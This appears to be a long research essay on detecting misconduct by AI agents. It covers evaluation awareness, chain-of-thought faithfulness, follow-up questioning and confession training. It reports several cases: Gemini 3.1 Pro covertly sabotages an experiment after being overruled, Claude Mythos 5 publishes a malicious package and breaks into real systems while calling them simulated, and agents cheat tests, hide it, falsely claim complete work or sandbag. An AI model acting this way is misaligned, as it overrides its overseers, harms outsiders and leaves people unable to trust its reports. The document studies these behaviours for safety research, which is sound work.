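Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the clearest reasoning about detection, in the simulated workplaces that Lynch and colleagues built in summer 2026. Gemini worked as a research agent on a fictional AI safety project and objected to a planned experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead overruled the objection, restricted where Gemini could post messages, and scheduled the experiment.

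Gemini reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It concluded that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly." It secretly altered the experiment so that it would appear to run normally but have no real effect, then reported success. It admitted the change only under direct questioning.

Gemini had already decided to interfere, and the risk of detection determined only how it would do so. It expected the team to undo its work if they noticed, not to punish it. In the terms of the model, *L* was close to zero but detection would cancel *G*, so the best choice was the method with the lowest *p*. Claude Sonnet 3.6 made a similar calculation in the 2025 blackmail test. Anthropic reports that it listed leaving evidence as a drawback of sending a threatening email, but sent one anyway, worded vaguely enough to be deniable.

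Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario, covertly in 11 and openly in eight. The other 11 models interfered covertly in one of their 220 combined runs, but many interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs. Most models that objected strongly enough to break the rules still told the team, which a model concerned only with getting its way would have had no reason to do. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by looking for versions in which Gemini misbehaved.

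The reasoning trace suggests that Gemini's secrecy depended on the risk of being caught. Confirming this would require rerunning this scenario with a different chance of detection, which nobody has done. We therefore don't know whether Gemini would have interfered openly if it had learned that the team never checked its messages.

### Being watched or being tested

A warning about monitoring may also make a model suspect it is being tested. If it then behaves better, the cause could be evaluation awareness rather than the risk of being caught. The two can overlap, because a model that believes it is being tested may assume that someone will read everything it does, which makes *p* close to 1. But a test also implies that the people and consequences are not real, which could make misconduct seem harmless.

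*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares how notices of monitoring and testing affect four models' refusals of harmful requests in ordinary chat, across six languages. Adding a short notice that responses were being logged to improve the service raised the refusal rate by 2.5 percentage points, while stating explicitly that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation raised it by 13.8 points. Routine logging is a mild threat, so a warning about penalties could still have a larger effect. The results suggest that studies of deterrence should check whether their warnings sound like a test.

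The best-known evidence on beliefs about testing is the gap in Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates in Anthropic's fictional office. It comes from 500 runs in which the experimenters told the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting:

| What Claude Opus 4 wrote | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
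| The scenario is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

The table shows only a correlation, because the experimenters did not choose which belief the model expressed in each run. The model may have behaved well because it thought it was being watched, but something else about a run, such as how seriously the model took the threat of replacement, could have affected both its conclusion and its behaviour. Anthropic also warns that what the model wrote may not be what it believed.

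Evaluation awareness does not explain Gemini's secrecy well. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These rates are similar, though so few runs could easily miss a real difference. Claude Opus 4, by contrast, behaved much better when it suspected a test.

### Which parts of the model hold

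There is fairly good evidence that agents respond to the size of a penalty. In the experiment by Zaman and colleagues, five reasoning models almost stopped lying when the penalty was certain and exceeded anything they could gain. Gemini 3 Flash's response to fines also supports this. The effect of deadlines suggests that agents in some settings also respond to the gain from breaking a rule, but the agents in the simulated town did not clearly do so.

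The evidence on the probability of detection is weaker. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 cheated less when they expected an audit, and news of a fine elsewhere greatly improved compliance in Grok and Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not respond to the auditor. No experiment here has raised a numerical probability of detection in steps while holding a stated penalty fixed, so nobody knows whether any current model changes its behaviour near the threshold the formula predicts.

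The model of a calculating agent, which weighs only the gain, the penalty and the risk of being caught, fails most clearly as a complete account of why agents follow rules. Calling a rule optional outweighed a large fine, and one clear instruction had more effect than the threat of an audit. The insurance company might therefore do better to tell its agent plainly not to sell people policies they don't need than to warn it about audits. It would still need the audits, because an agent may write about getting caught and go ahead anyway, and a warning might have stopped an agent that never mentioned the risk.

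## Does the reasoning an agent writes down explain what it does?

The reasoning an agent writes down only partly explains what it does. It can leave out something that influenced the agent's action, and even reasoning that does drive the action can rest on a biased reading of the evidence. The best-documented example is Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious code on the real internet while writing that it was in a simulation. When investigators edited the transcript to make the internet look more real, the model wrote much more often that its target might be real, but it kept attacking about as often as before.

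### Planting a cue

In the usual test of faithfulness, an experimenter asks a model a question, then asks it again with a cue added to the prompt, such as a remark that favours a particular answer. If the answer reliably changes to match the cue over many runs, the cue influenced it. The experimenter then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

Suppose the insurance agent tells a customer that she doesn't need a policy. The experimenter then adds a line about this month's poor sales to the agent's instructions, and the agent recommends a policy. If the agent writes only about the customer's family in its reasoning trace, it has left out the reason for the change.

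Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) both used this kind of test and found that models frequently based an answer on a hint without mentioning it, according to the summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this failure as a shortcut. Faithful reasoning follows the path *P* → *C* → *A*, where *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer directly (*P* → *A*), so the chain of thought can look plausible even though it didn't produce the answer.

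Earlier studies covered at most four models each, as *Lie to Me* (2026) points out, and they commonly put the cue in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 current models. Their cue was information about the user's leanings, for example on politics or ethics, which an agent might come across in ordinary work. One scenario concerns a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

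Gema and colleagues checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is a stricter standard than requiring only a mention of the cue, because a trace can mention the user's politics without connecting them to the answer.

The answers followed the user's leanings in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the models received the cue. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

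Anyone overseeing an agent needs to know how often it adapts an answer silently, without recording the decision to do so. If a model follows the cue in a share *F* of runs and records the decision in a share *V* of those, the silent share is *F*(1 − *V*). With *F* = 0.5 and *V* = 0.4, that is 30% of all runs. The exact rates in this study depend on the judge. A second judge found recorded decisions more often for every model, but both gaps also appeared in its results.

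These gaps matter for manipulation because an agent often learns about people through its tools. If the insurance agent reads in a customer record that a woman has lost her brother, it may adapt its message to her grief without writing down that it decided to. But the models in this test were agreeing with users rather than exploiting them, so the rates may not apply to manipulation.

A planted cue also reveals only the influence the experimenter thought of, and some failures appear without one. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a finding by Arcuschin and colleagues that a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The reasoning for at least one of those answers must be wrong, whatever produced the answer.

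*Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises research from 2025 suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on its answer. Reasoning traces also do not necessarily become more informative as models improve. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

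### The malicious Python package

Cue tests mostly involve short answers to isolated questions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines traces from agents that worked for many hours and did real damage. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that an outside partner built. These are separate from the incident at UK AISI. The most serious of the four involved Mythos 5.

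Mythos 5 had to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Early in the run, it found login details that led to the real internet. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software, because it expected an employee of the fictional company to install the package.

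Mythos 5 spent most of the session getting the account it needed to publish the package, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically examine new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package in under an hour.

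Mythos 5's trace generally described its environment as a simulation. At one point, the model noticed the bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and carried on. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

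To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the system was real, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate instances of the model, without the preceding transcript. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its trace from the original run, Mythos 5 clearly described the results that way for only three actions, or about 1%. It described them as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address whether they were real or simulated for the other 27%.

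The comparison is not quite fair, because the separate instances had to answer a question, while the original agent was working on its task and didn't need to comment on every result. But the original agent's silence explains only a small part of the gap. When it did state a view in its trace, it favoured simulation more than 98% of the time.

Mythos 5 could also have been honestly mistaken. Its instructions contained a false statement about internet access, and the exercise did include simulated machines. A model that trusted those instructions had some reason to think a realistic website was simulated. That reason weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, yet Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

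Habit, another innocent explanation, cannot account for the gap. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may lean towards concluding that it is in one whenever it is unsure. But the separate instances had the same training and usually chose "real", so something about the run itself must have changed how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence.

### Changing the evidence

A biased belief might still control what an agent does. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were fake, evidence that they were real should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic tested this by resampling the run from two points, one where the model was still exploring its surroundings and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. They edited or added a tool result to include signs of a real or a simulated system, such as a genuine or fake security certificate, and let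 the model continue for five turns.

At the second point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, and evidence of a real system raised that share to 88%. The share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, it acted outside the exercise in between 74% and 89% of runs, and the evidence had no clear effect. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

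The 88% is a share of runs, not a measure of the model's confidence. In some runs, its estimate of the chance that the target was real may have risen only slightly. Even so, an agent that weighed possible harm to outsiders should have become more cautious in at least some runs.

When the investigators made a blunter edit, adding a line that said the address was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So the difference between real and simulated did affect the model's behaviour, but only when the transcript left almost no room for doubt. Otherwise, the model resolved the doubt in favour of finishing the task.

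This result seems to conflict with UK AISI's experiment, where adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer and the internet were real did not stop the same model. Where the statements were placed may explain the difference. UK AISI put them in a summary of earlier work and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, whereas Anthropic put its line directly before the decision.

A further test supports this explanation. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns separated it from the harmful action:

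| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The investigators suspect a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. They saw the same pattern in the two other incidents they studied in depth. But the test may exaggerate how quickly a reminder loses its effect. The intervening turns presumably came from the original run, which had no reminder, so in the edited transcript the agent appears to have already ignored the reminder. A model reading that transcript may simply continue in the same way.

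Agents may be more likely to follow rules that are present from the start. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's instructions included one sentence about scope before the model had settled on a course of action, and this prevented most of its attacks.

Language models graded most of the outputs in these experiments, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage. The resampled runs also began partway through a transcript that already contained misconduct, so they show what would have changed Mythos 5's behavior but don't measure how often it would behave that way from the beginning.

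### When the trace drives the action

The relationship between traces and actions looks different in a second incident, which involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The model worked on its exercise as intended until the target machine reached its 24-hour limit and the test software shut it down. The model then searched for the machine and reached the public internet.

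Unlike Mythos 5, the research model investigated whether the internet was real. It used about 50,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) on this and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then found unrelated machines near its old target's address, assumed they were other competitors' targets, broke into one system and downloaded files. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

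The model rarely backed off after recognising the company, although in the original run its conduct seemed to improve as soon as its belief did. When the investigators resampled from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of runs. When they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, it never did.

They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if it had written the sentence itself:

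| Sentence inserted into the reasoning | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| The situation is real | 100% |
| A neutral statement | 14% |
| The internet is simulated | 0% |

The trace therefore affected what the model did, since changing its statements about reality greatly changed the model's behavior. A sentence that an experimenter inserts may influence the model more than one the model writes itself, and even the neutral statement raised the rate above 5.5%. But this effect cannot explain the difference between 14% and 100%.

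The trace was also biased. The investigators showed each piece of evidence from the model's deliberations to a separate instance, as they had done for Mythos 5:

| | Separate instances: signs of a real system | Original trace: signs of a real system | Original trace: signs of a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% | 72% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% | 38% |

The research model appears less biased, partly because its figures cover only the period when it was considering the question. But when the investigators replayed its deliberations, it again concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays.

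A trace can drive an action and still be biased, because its influence on the action is separate from how well it reflects the evidence. In the research model, the trace strongly influenced the action but reflected the evidence in a biased way.

The same thing could happen with an insurance agent that seizes on a customer's one remark about a niece and writes in its reasoning that the customer wants to protect her family. If the agent stops pushing the policy when an experimenter deletes that claim, the claim was part of why it pushed. A test that looks only for hidden influences could pass this reasoning, because the stated reason is a real cause. But the reasoning leaves out why the agent read the customer's remarks so selectively, and the agent may be unable to report that.

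The task itself probably made the research model read the evidence selectively. When the investigators showed it only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, it never attacked the real targets, but it always began searching for simulated ones. When they changed its instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty, it had less need to find a reason to continue, and it gave up in every run within four turns of finding its target gone.

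The models' traces also contained different reasons for continuing. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote correctly that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation. After faulty software had blocked its eight attempts to end the task, it also treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise.

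Opus 4.7's trace was still a fairly good guide to what would stop it. The model already accepted that its target was real, so more evidence of this should not have changed its behaviour. It engaged with the company's systems in about 67% of runs with the evidence and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The trace correctly indicated that the attack depended on a belief about permission, but it gave little sign of how poorly supported that belief was, because the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

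### What the activations add

Neither reading traces nor editing transcripts shows whether Mythos 5 internally represented its targets as real while it wrote that they were simulated. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's activations. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a short text description. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word.

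The template lens found slightly more signs of doubt than the text contained. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Similarly, the autoencoder described a real environment for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulated one, although nothing in the nearby text suggested that it was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real page with a payment button.

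Anthropic rightly considers these results inconclusive on their own. An autoencoder can confabulate, producing a fluent description of something the activations do not contain. The template lens gives only scores for single words, which are hard to interpret. The 19% also means little unless we know how often the autoencoder would describe a simulation as real, since a good imitation of a payment page could easily produce activations similar to those from a real one.

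Some autoencoder descriptions of the model's later answers to investigators mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but this appeared reliably in only 4% of answers. Anthropic also gives an innocent explanation, which is that the description may only restate the text, because the model was arguing in those answers that its surroundings were simulated.

Even correct readings would show only that Mythos 5 represented some doubt, because none of them came from altering the activations.

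Anthropic now also uses activation readings in its routine audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that these readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

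### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July 2026. It presented them as closer to operational failures than model failures, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. News coverage repeated this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation".

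By the end of August, Anthropic had become less certain. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggested that the models might have interpreted evidence in ways that preserved their original belief, and left open how much they had known. In September, Anthropic's full assessment withdrew the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that its early analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

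In the revised account, the investigators conclude that Mythos 5 reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly, but not that it lied in its trace. They found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest there, though its answers to their follow-up questions sometimes contradicted one another. Their conclusion is consistent with a model that never clearly represented the truth or one that had doubts and did not pursue them.

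The investigators still say they trust traces and follow-up answers most in practice, because researchers have the most experience with them, and that they are less certain about resampling and activations. Caution about newer methods is sensible, but in July the reasoning in the trace misled both the company and one of its automated monitors, and the other methods exposed the problem.

A single trace can even support opposite conclusions about whether the model thought its environment was real. In UK AISI's 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often described online services as real in one part of a transcript and as simulated in another. Mythos 5 argued in one passage that a security certificate proved it had reached the real GitHub, but dismissed such a certificate as part of the simulation in another. An investigator who relied on either passage alone would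 get the model's view wrong.

If training rewards what a model writes in its trace, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning and hide the rest. Developers therefore try not to reward the trace, but Anthropic disclosed in its August post that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident.

### From hacking to manipulation

In the two main cases, Mythos 5 harmed outsiders with code and the research model broke into machines, and neither had to persuade anybody. We therefore cannot use the rates in these experiments to estimate how often an agent that manipulates people gives a misleading account of what it did. The setting was also unusual because hacking exercises do contain fake targets, so an agent can easily excuse an attack by saying that its target was fake. A sales agent would usually have less reason to think that its customer was not real.

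But an agent can also excuse harming people by writing that they aren't real. Anthropic later built simulated exercises that reproduced parts of its own incidents and of the UK AISI incident, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, versus 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it wrote that the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. It never took a severely harmful action in a run where it wrote that both were real.

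This pattern suggests that Mythos 5 does serious harm only when its reasoning includes some explanation of why nobody will get hurt. But the exercises were simulations, so that explanation was correct, and the auditing model was trying to provoke misconduct. The figures also cover several kinds of harm, not only deceiving people.

An agent assigned a harmful goal may not need to justify manipulating a customer, because it can treat the instruction as sufficient reason. An agent with a legitimate sales target would have to find a justification, such as that the customer will be glad of the policy later. Biased reasoning is therefore likely to be a bigger problem when agents manipulate people without being told to.

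Investigators could use the same methods to look for it. They could show each of the retired woman's remarks to separate instances of the model, ask whether the remark suggests she needs life insurance, and compare the answers with the agent's trace. They could also add a clear statement that nobody depends on her income and see whether the agent stops selling or only changes its reasons. The results would be harder to interpret than Anthropic's, because what a customer needs is more open to reasonable disagreement than whether a website is real.

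If reasoning is most faithful when the model needs it for the task, an elaborate deception should leave more evidence in the trace than a simple one. In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 could hardly have coordinated two false identities without working out when each should speak, and the summary of its reasoning contained that plan. An agent could mention a dead brother at the right moment without writing anything about it in its trace, because this takes only one sentence and almost no planning.

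## Do agents tell the truth when questioned about what they did?

Agents sometimes tell the truth when questioned, but their answers depend heavily on when and how someone asks. A specific question about an action can reveal something the agent omitted from its own report. Questions about what an agent believed are less useful, because the same model can contradict itself within one run. Agents that admit they may be doing harm often continue anyway.

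### Three ways an answer can fail

Suppose a supervisor asks the insurance agent whether it used the death of the woman's brother to pressure her, and the agent wrongly says no. If the software has deleted the reasoning behind that message, the agent may be guessing. If the plan is still in its notes, it has the correct answer and is concealing it. Even if the agent admits what it did and agrees that it was wrong, it may still send a similar message to the next bereaved customer.

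Better records help an agent that does not know what it did. An agent that knows but stays silent needs a reason to be honest, and better records do little to provide one. If an agent admits the problem but carries on, more questions will not help, and somebody has to stop it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty from ignorance by comparing what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. More capable models got more facts right but were not necessarily more honest.

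### Pausing a run to ask

Anthropic relied heavily on follow-up questions when it assessed the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Investigators cut off a transcript at a chosen action, added a message from a human asking about the situation, and sampled many answers. For example, a copy of the model given the first 70 actions is in almost the same position as the original agent was after action 70.

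The two positions differ slightly, since no human had spoken to the original agent during its run. A model can infer from a question that somebody is paying attention, and may also pick up a hint about the right answer. Anthropic found that the model often responded differently to a general question such as "What's going on?" than to a pointed one about whether it was connected to the real internet.

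Claude Opus 4.7's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. The model had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When the investigators asked whether it had authorisation to access the system, 75% of its answers were yes. They then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model admitted every time that it did not have permission.

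The second question may have made the model examine an assumption it had never checked. But the question also strongly implied that the authorisation was missing, and models tend to agree with the people they talk to. A useful control would be to ask a model the same question in an exercise that a real company had agreed to join. If the model still conceded, its concession would be poor evidence of what it knew.

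An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into a stranger's machine, but it seems more likely to have been unaware that the owner was not part of the exercise. It said in every answer that it had authorisation. When asked what it was attacking, it said in 79% of answers that the targets belonged to the exercise and in the rest that their real owners were taking part. It never gave an unrelated third party as the most likely answer.

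### Mythos 5's changing answers

Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious Python package while writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic paused this run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems:

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to the plan (around action 70) | About 88% |
| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
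| By action 250 | About 15% |
| After the software first summarised the transcript (around action 870), including when the model published the package | Near zero |
| After the second summary (around action 1,690) | About 40%, then about 30% |

The 88% includes any answer in which Mythos 5 admitted that harm was possible. Most of these admissions were hedged, for example by putting the chance at 10%, so the figure is not the rate at which the model confessed to a real attack. But Mythos 5 did recognise a risk when it committed to the plan, and it mentioned that risk less as it went on, even though it kept seeing signs that the internet was real.

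An investigator who questioned the agent only when it published the package would have heard it express almost no doubt. The jump after the second summary suggests that its answers depended partly on how the software had condensed its history. An answer given late in a run is therefore weak evidence of what the agent thought when it made the decision.

Admissions also depended on the stated audience, rising from 13% to 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when it writes to humans, which would mean that it recognizes them but doesn't report them. A promise of privacy might also encourage a model to speculate more freely. Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

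When Mythos 5 admitted a risk, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the investigator pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2%.

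The model had learned nothing new about the target between those two answers. Anthropic argues that when two of the model's answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what it believed. The model may instead have had no settled belief and given whichever figure best suited its next step. Questioning the model changed the risk it stated far more often than it changed what it did.

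### Admitting a bias and carrying on

The internal research model, which had concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, criticised itself much more readily. The investigators told it that it had treated evidence that it was in a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence that it was not, and asked whether this was biased. It admitted the bias at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28% of answers, it also concluded that its environment was real.

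This was a leading question, so some of the concessions may have been politeness. But the criticism was accurate, and in some answers the model named specific mistakes, such as setting a much higher standard for evidence of reality than for evidence of simulation. The model could recognise its bias once somebody described it, but in most answers it did not change its conclusion.

The investigators also asked the agent whether it would take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not. It continued with the task anyway in 210 of those 225 cases (93%), usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

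These answers are technically consistent, because an agent can refuse to attack real targets and still attack one it considers simulated. But its promise offers little protection if the agent itself decides which targets are real and interprets the evidence in a way that favours continuing.

Statements that models make before a task can be just as uninformative. Ozer and Nti gave models written dilemmas about taking shortcuts, followed by coding tasks with a faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemma responses, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs. Across the seven models, stated willingness to take shortcuts was almost unrelated to actual cheating (correlation 0.08). The dilemmas and the coding tasks differed in content, which probably explains some of the mismatch.

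Newer Claude models answer more candidly. When Anthropic showed several models the Mythos 5 transcript and asked about the reasoning in it, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged the bias in nearly every answer, while Mythos 5 did so in about 23%. The newer models were commenting on another model's conduct, which may be easier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Mythos 5 was asked about the research model's transcript instead of its own, it acknowledged bias in only about 37% of answers.

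### What agents leave out of their reports

Most people who use an agent read its final report and never question it further, but what they learn can depend on whether they ask a follow-up question. In one of the simulated workplaces that Lynch and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it objected to. Before reporting, it considered whether to mention this, decided that its instructions only asked for a summary of operations, and reported that the run had completed successfully.

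The fictional project lead then asked specifically whether the run had used the approved files, whether the summary left out any local changes, and whether the team could treat the run as the one it had reviewed. Gemini now admitted that it had replaced the files by hand and that the experiment had therefore done nothing. It later said that these questions "left me no room to lie by omission."

That explanation is a self-report, but it agrees with Gemini's earlier private reasoning about the need to intervene subtly. Gemini could have reported what it had done earlier, but did so only when hiding it would have required a direct lie. The lead's questions worked because they concerned files and changes that anybody could check. A vaguer question, such as whether everything had gone well, would have left Gemini free to repeat its summary. This single transcript cannot show how often specific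 questions succeed.

The coding agents that cheated provide a larger sample. Ozer and Nti used two AI judges to compare each agent's reasoning with its final report, and counted a finding only when both judges agreed:

| Model | Cheating runs | Recognised the conflict | Explained it clearly to the user | Recognised it and did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 82% |
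| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| All five | 467 | 97% | 30% | 34% |

Ignorance explains very little of this behavior. Nearly all the agents had written about the conflict in their reasoning, but a third of them then said nothing about it or misrepresented their code. Many of the others disclosed it only in part, describing the special case in neutral terms such as "compatibility value" without admitting that it broke the specification. Others reported that all the tests had passed, which was true but misleading. Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen but always told the user at least something about it, so a model's willingness to break a rule is a poor guide to whether it will admit doing so.

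*BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. In 291 (43%) of 681 runs where the agent exploited a shortcut, it identified the shortcut in its own writing but presented it as a successful strategy.

Agents also misreport ordinary work when they have broken no rule. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a company's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to describe the review's scope. All the files fit within the amount of text that each model could read at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

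The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. Nobody had told the agents to lie or pressured them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

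It is less clear that these agents were concealing anything. They had access to the record of which files they had opened, but they may have written the report without consulting it. That would be careless, like signing a checklist without looking back through it, but it is different from lying or having no way to know the truth. Smyth and colleagues deliberately measure only whether the claim matches the record, so their results do not show whether the agents were lying or careless. They also chose demanding collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce misreporting, so the rates probably overstate how often agents misreport easy work.

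One proposed explanation is that training often rewards reports that look successful. If a grader reads only the final report, an agent that admits to skipping half the files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to remove that incentive by having the model write a separate report, called a confession. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks it to list the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied, assess whether the answer satisfied each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

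Training rewards the main answer and the honesty of the confession independently, so a model that cheated on a task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

A model could still try to fool the judge that scores confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honesty to earn more reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, cheating earns more reward on average. Let *q* be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession and *h* the probability that it accepts a false one. If acceptance earns the same reward either way, the model does best by confessing honestly whenever *q* > *h*. If *h* is 50%, an honest confession needs only a better than even chance of acceptance, and a model that cheated on purpose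 can point to the evidence.

OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences of particular lengths, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model admitted failure more often as training went on, eventually nearly 100% of the time.

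Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model didn't misbehave. If it had misbehaved in half of them, it would have concealed or missed about 9% of its violations, but if it had misbehaved in only 10%, it would have concealed or missed 44%.

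OpenAI reports that almost all the violations missed in confessions came from real confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confession training therefore leaves much of this problem unsolved. It is harder to tell how much the training helps when a model knows it committed a violation but doesn't report it, because the tests encouraged misconduct in the main answer, not lies in the confession.

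The follow-up by Barak and colleagues used a somewhat improved version of the training and compared confessions before and after it. The main change was that the model more often counted its bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. This may reflect greater care as much as greater honesty.

Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which models may deliberately answer badly because a high score would prevent their deployment. In their confessions, the models often admitted giving wrong answers but not that they had done so to avoid a high score. An investigator can confirm from a log that an answer was wrong, but would need the confession to learn the motive.

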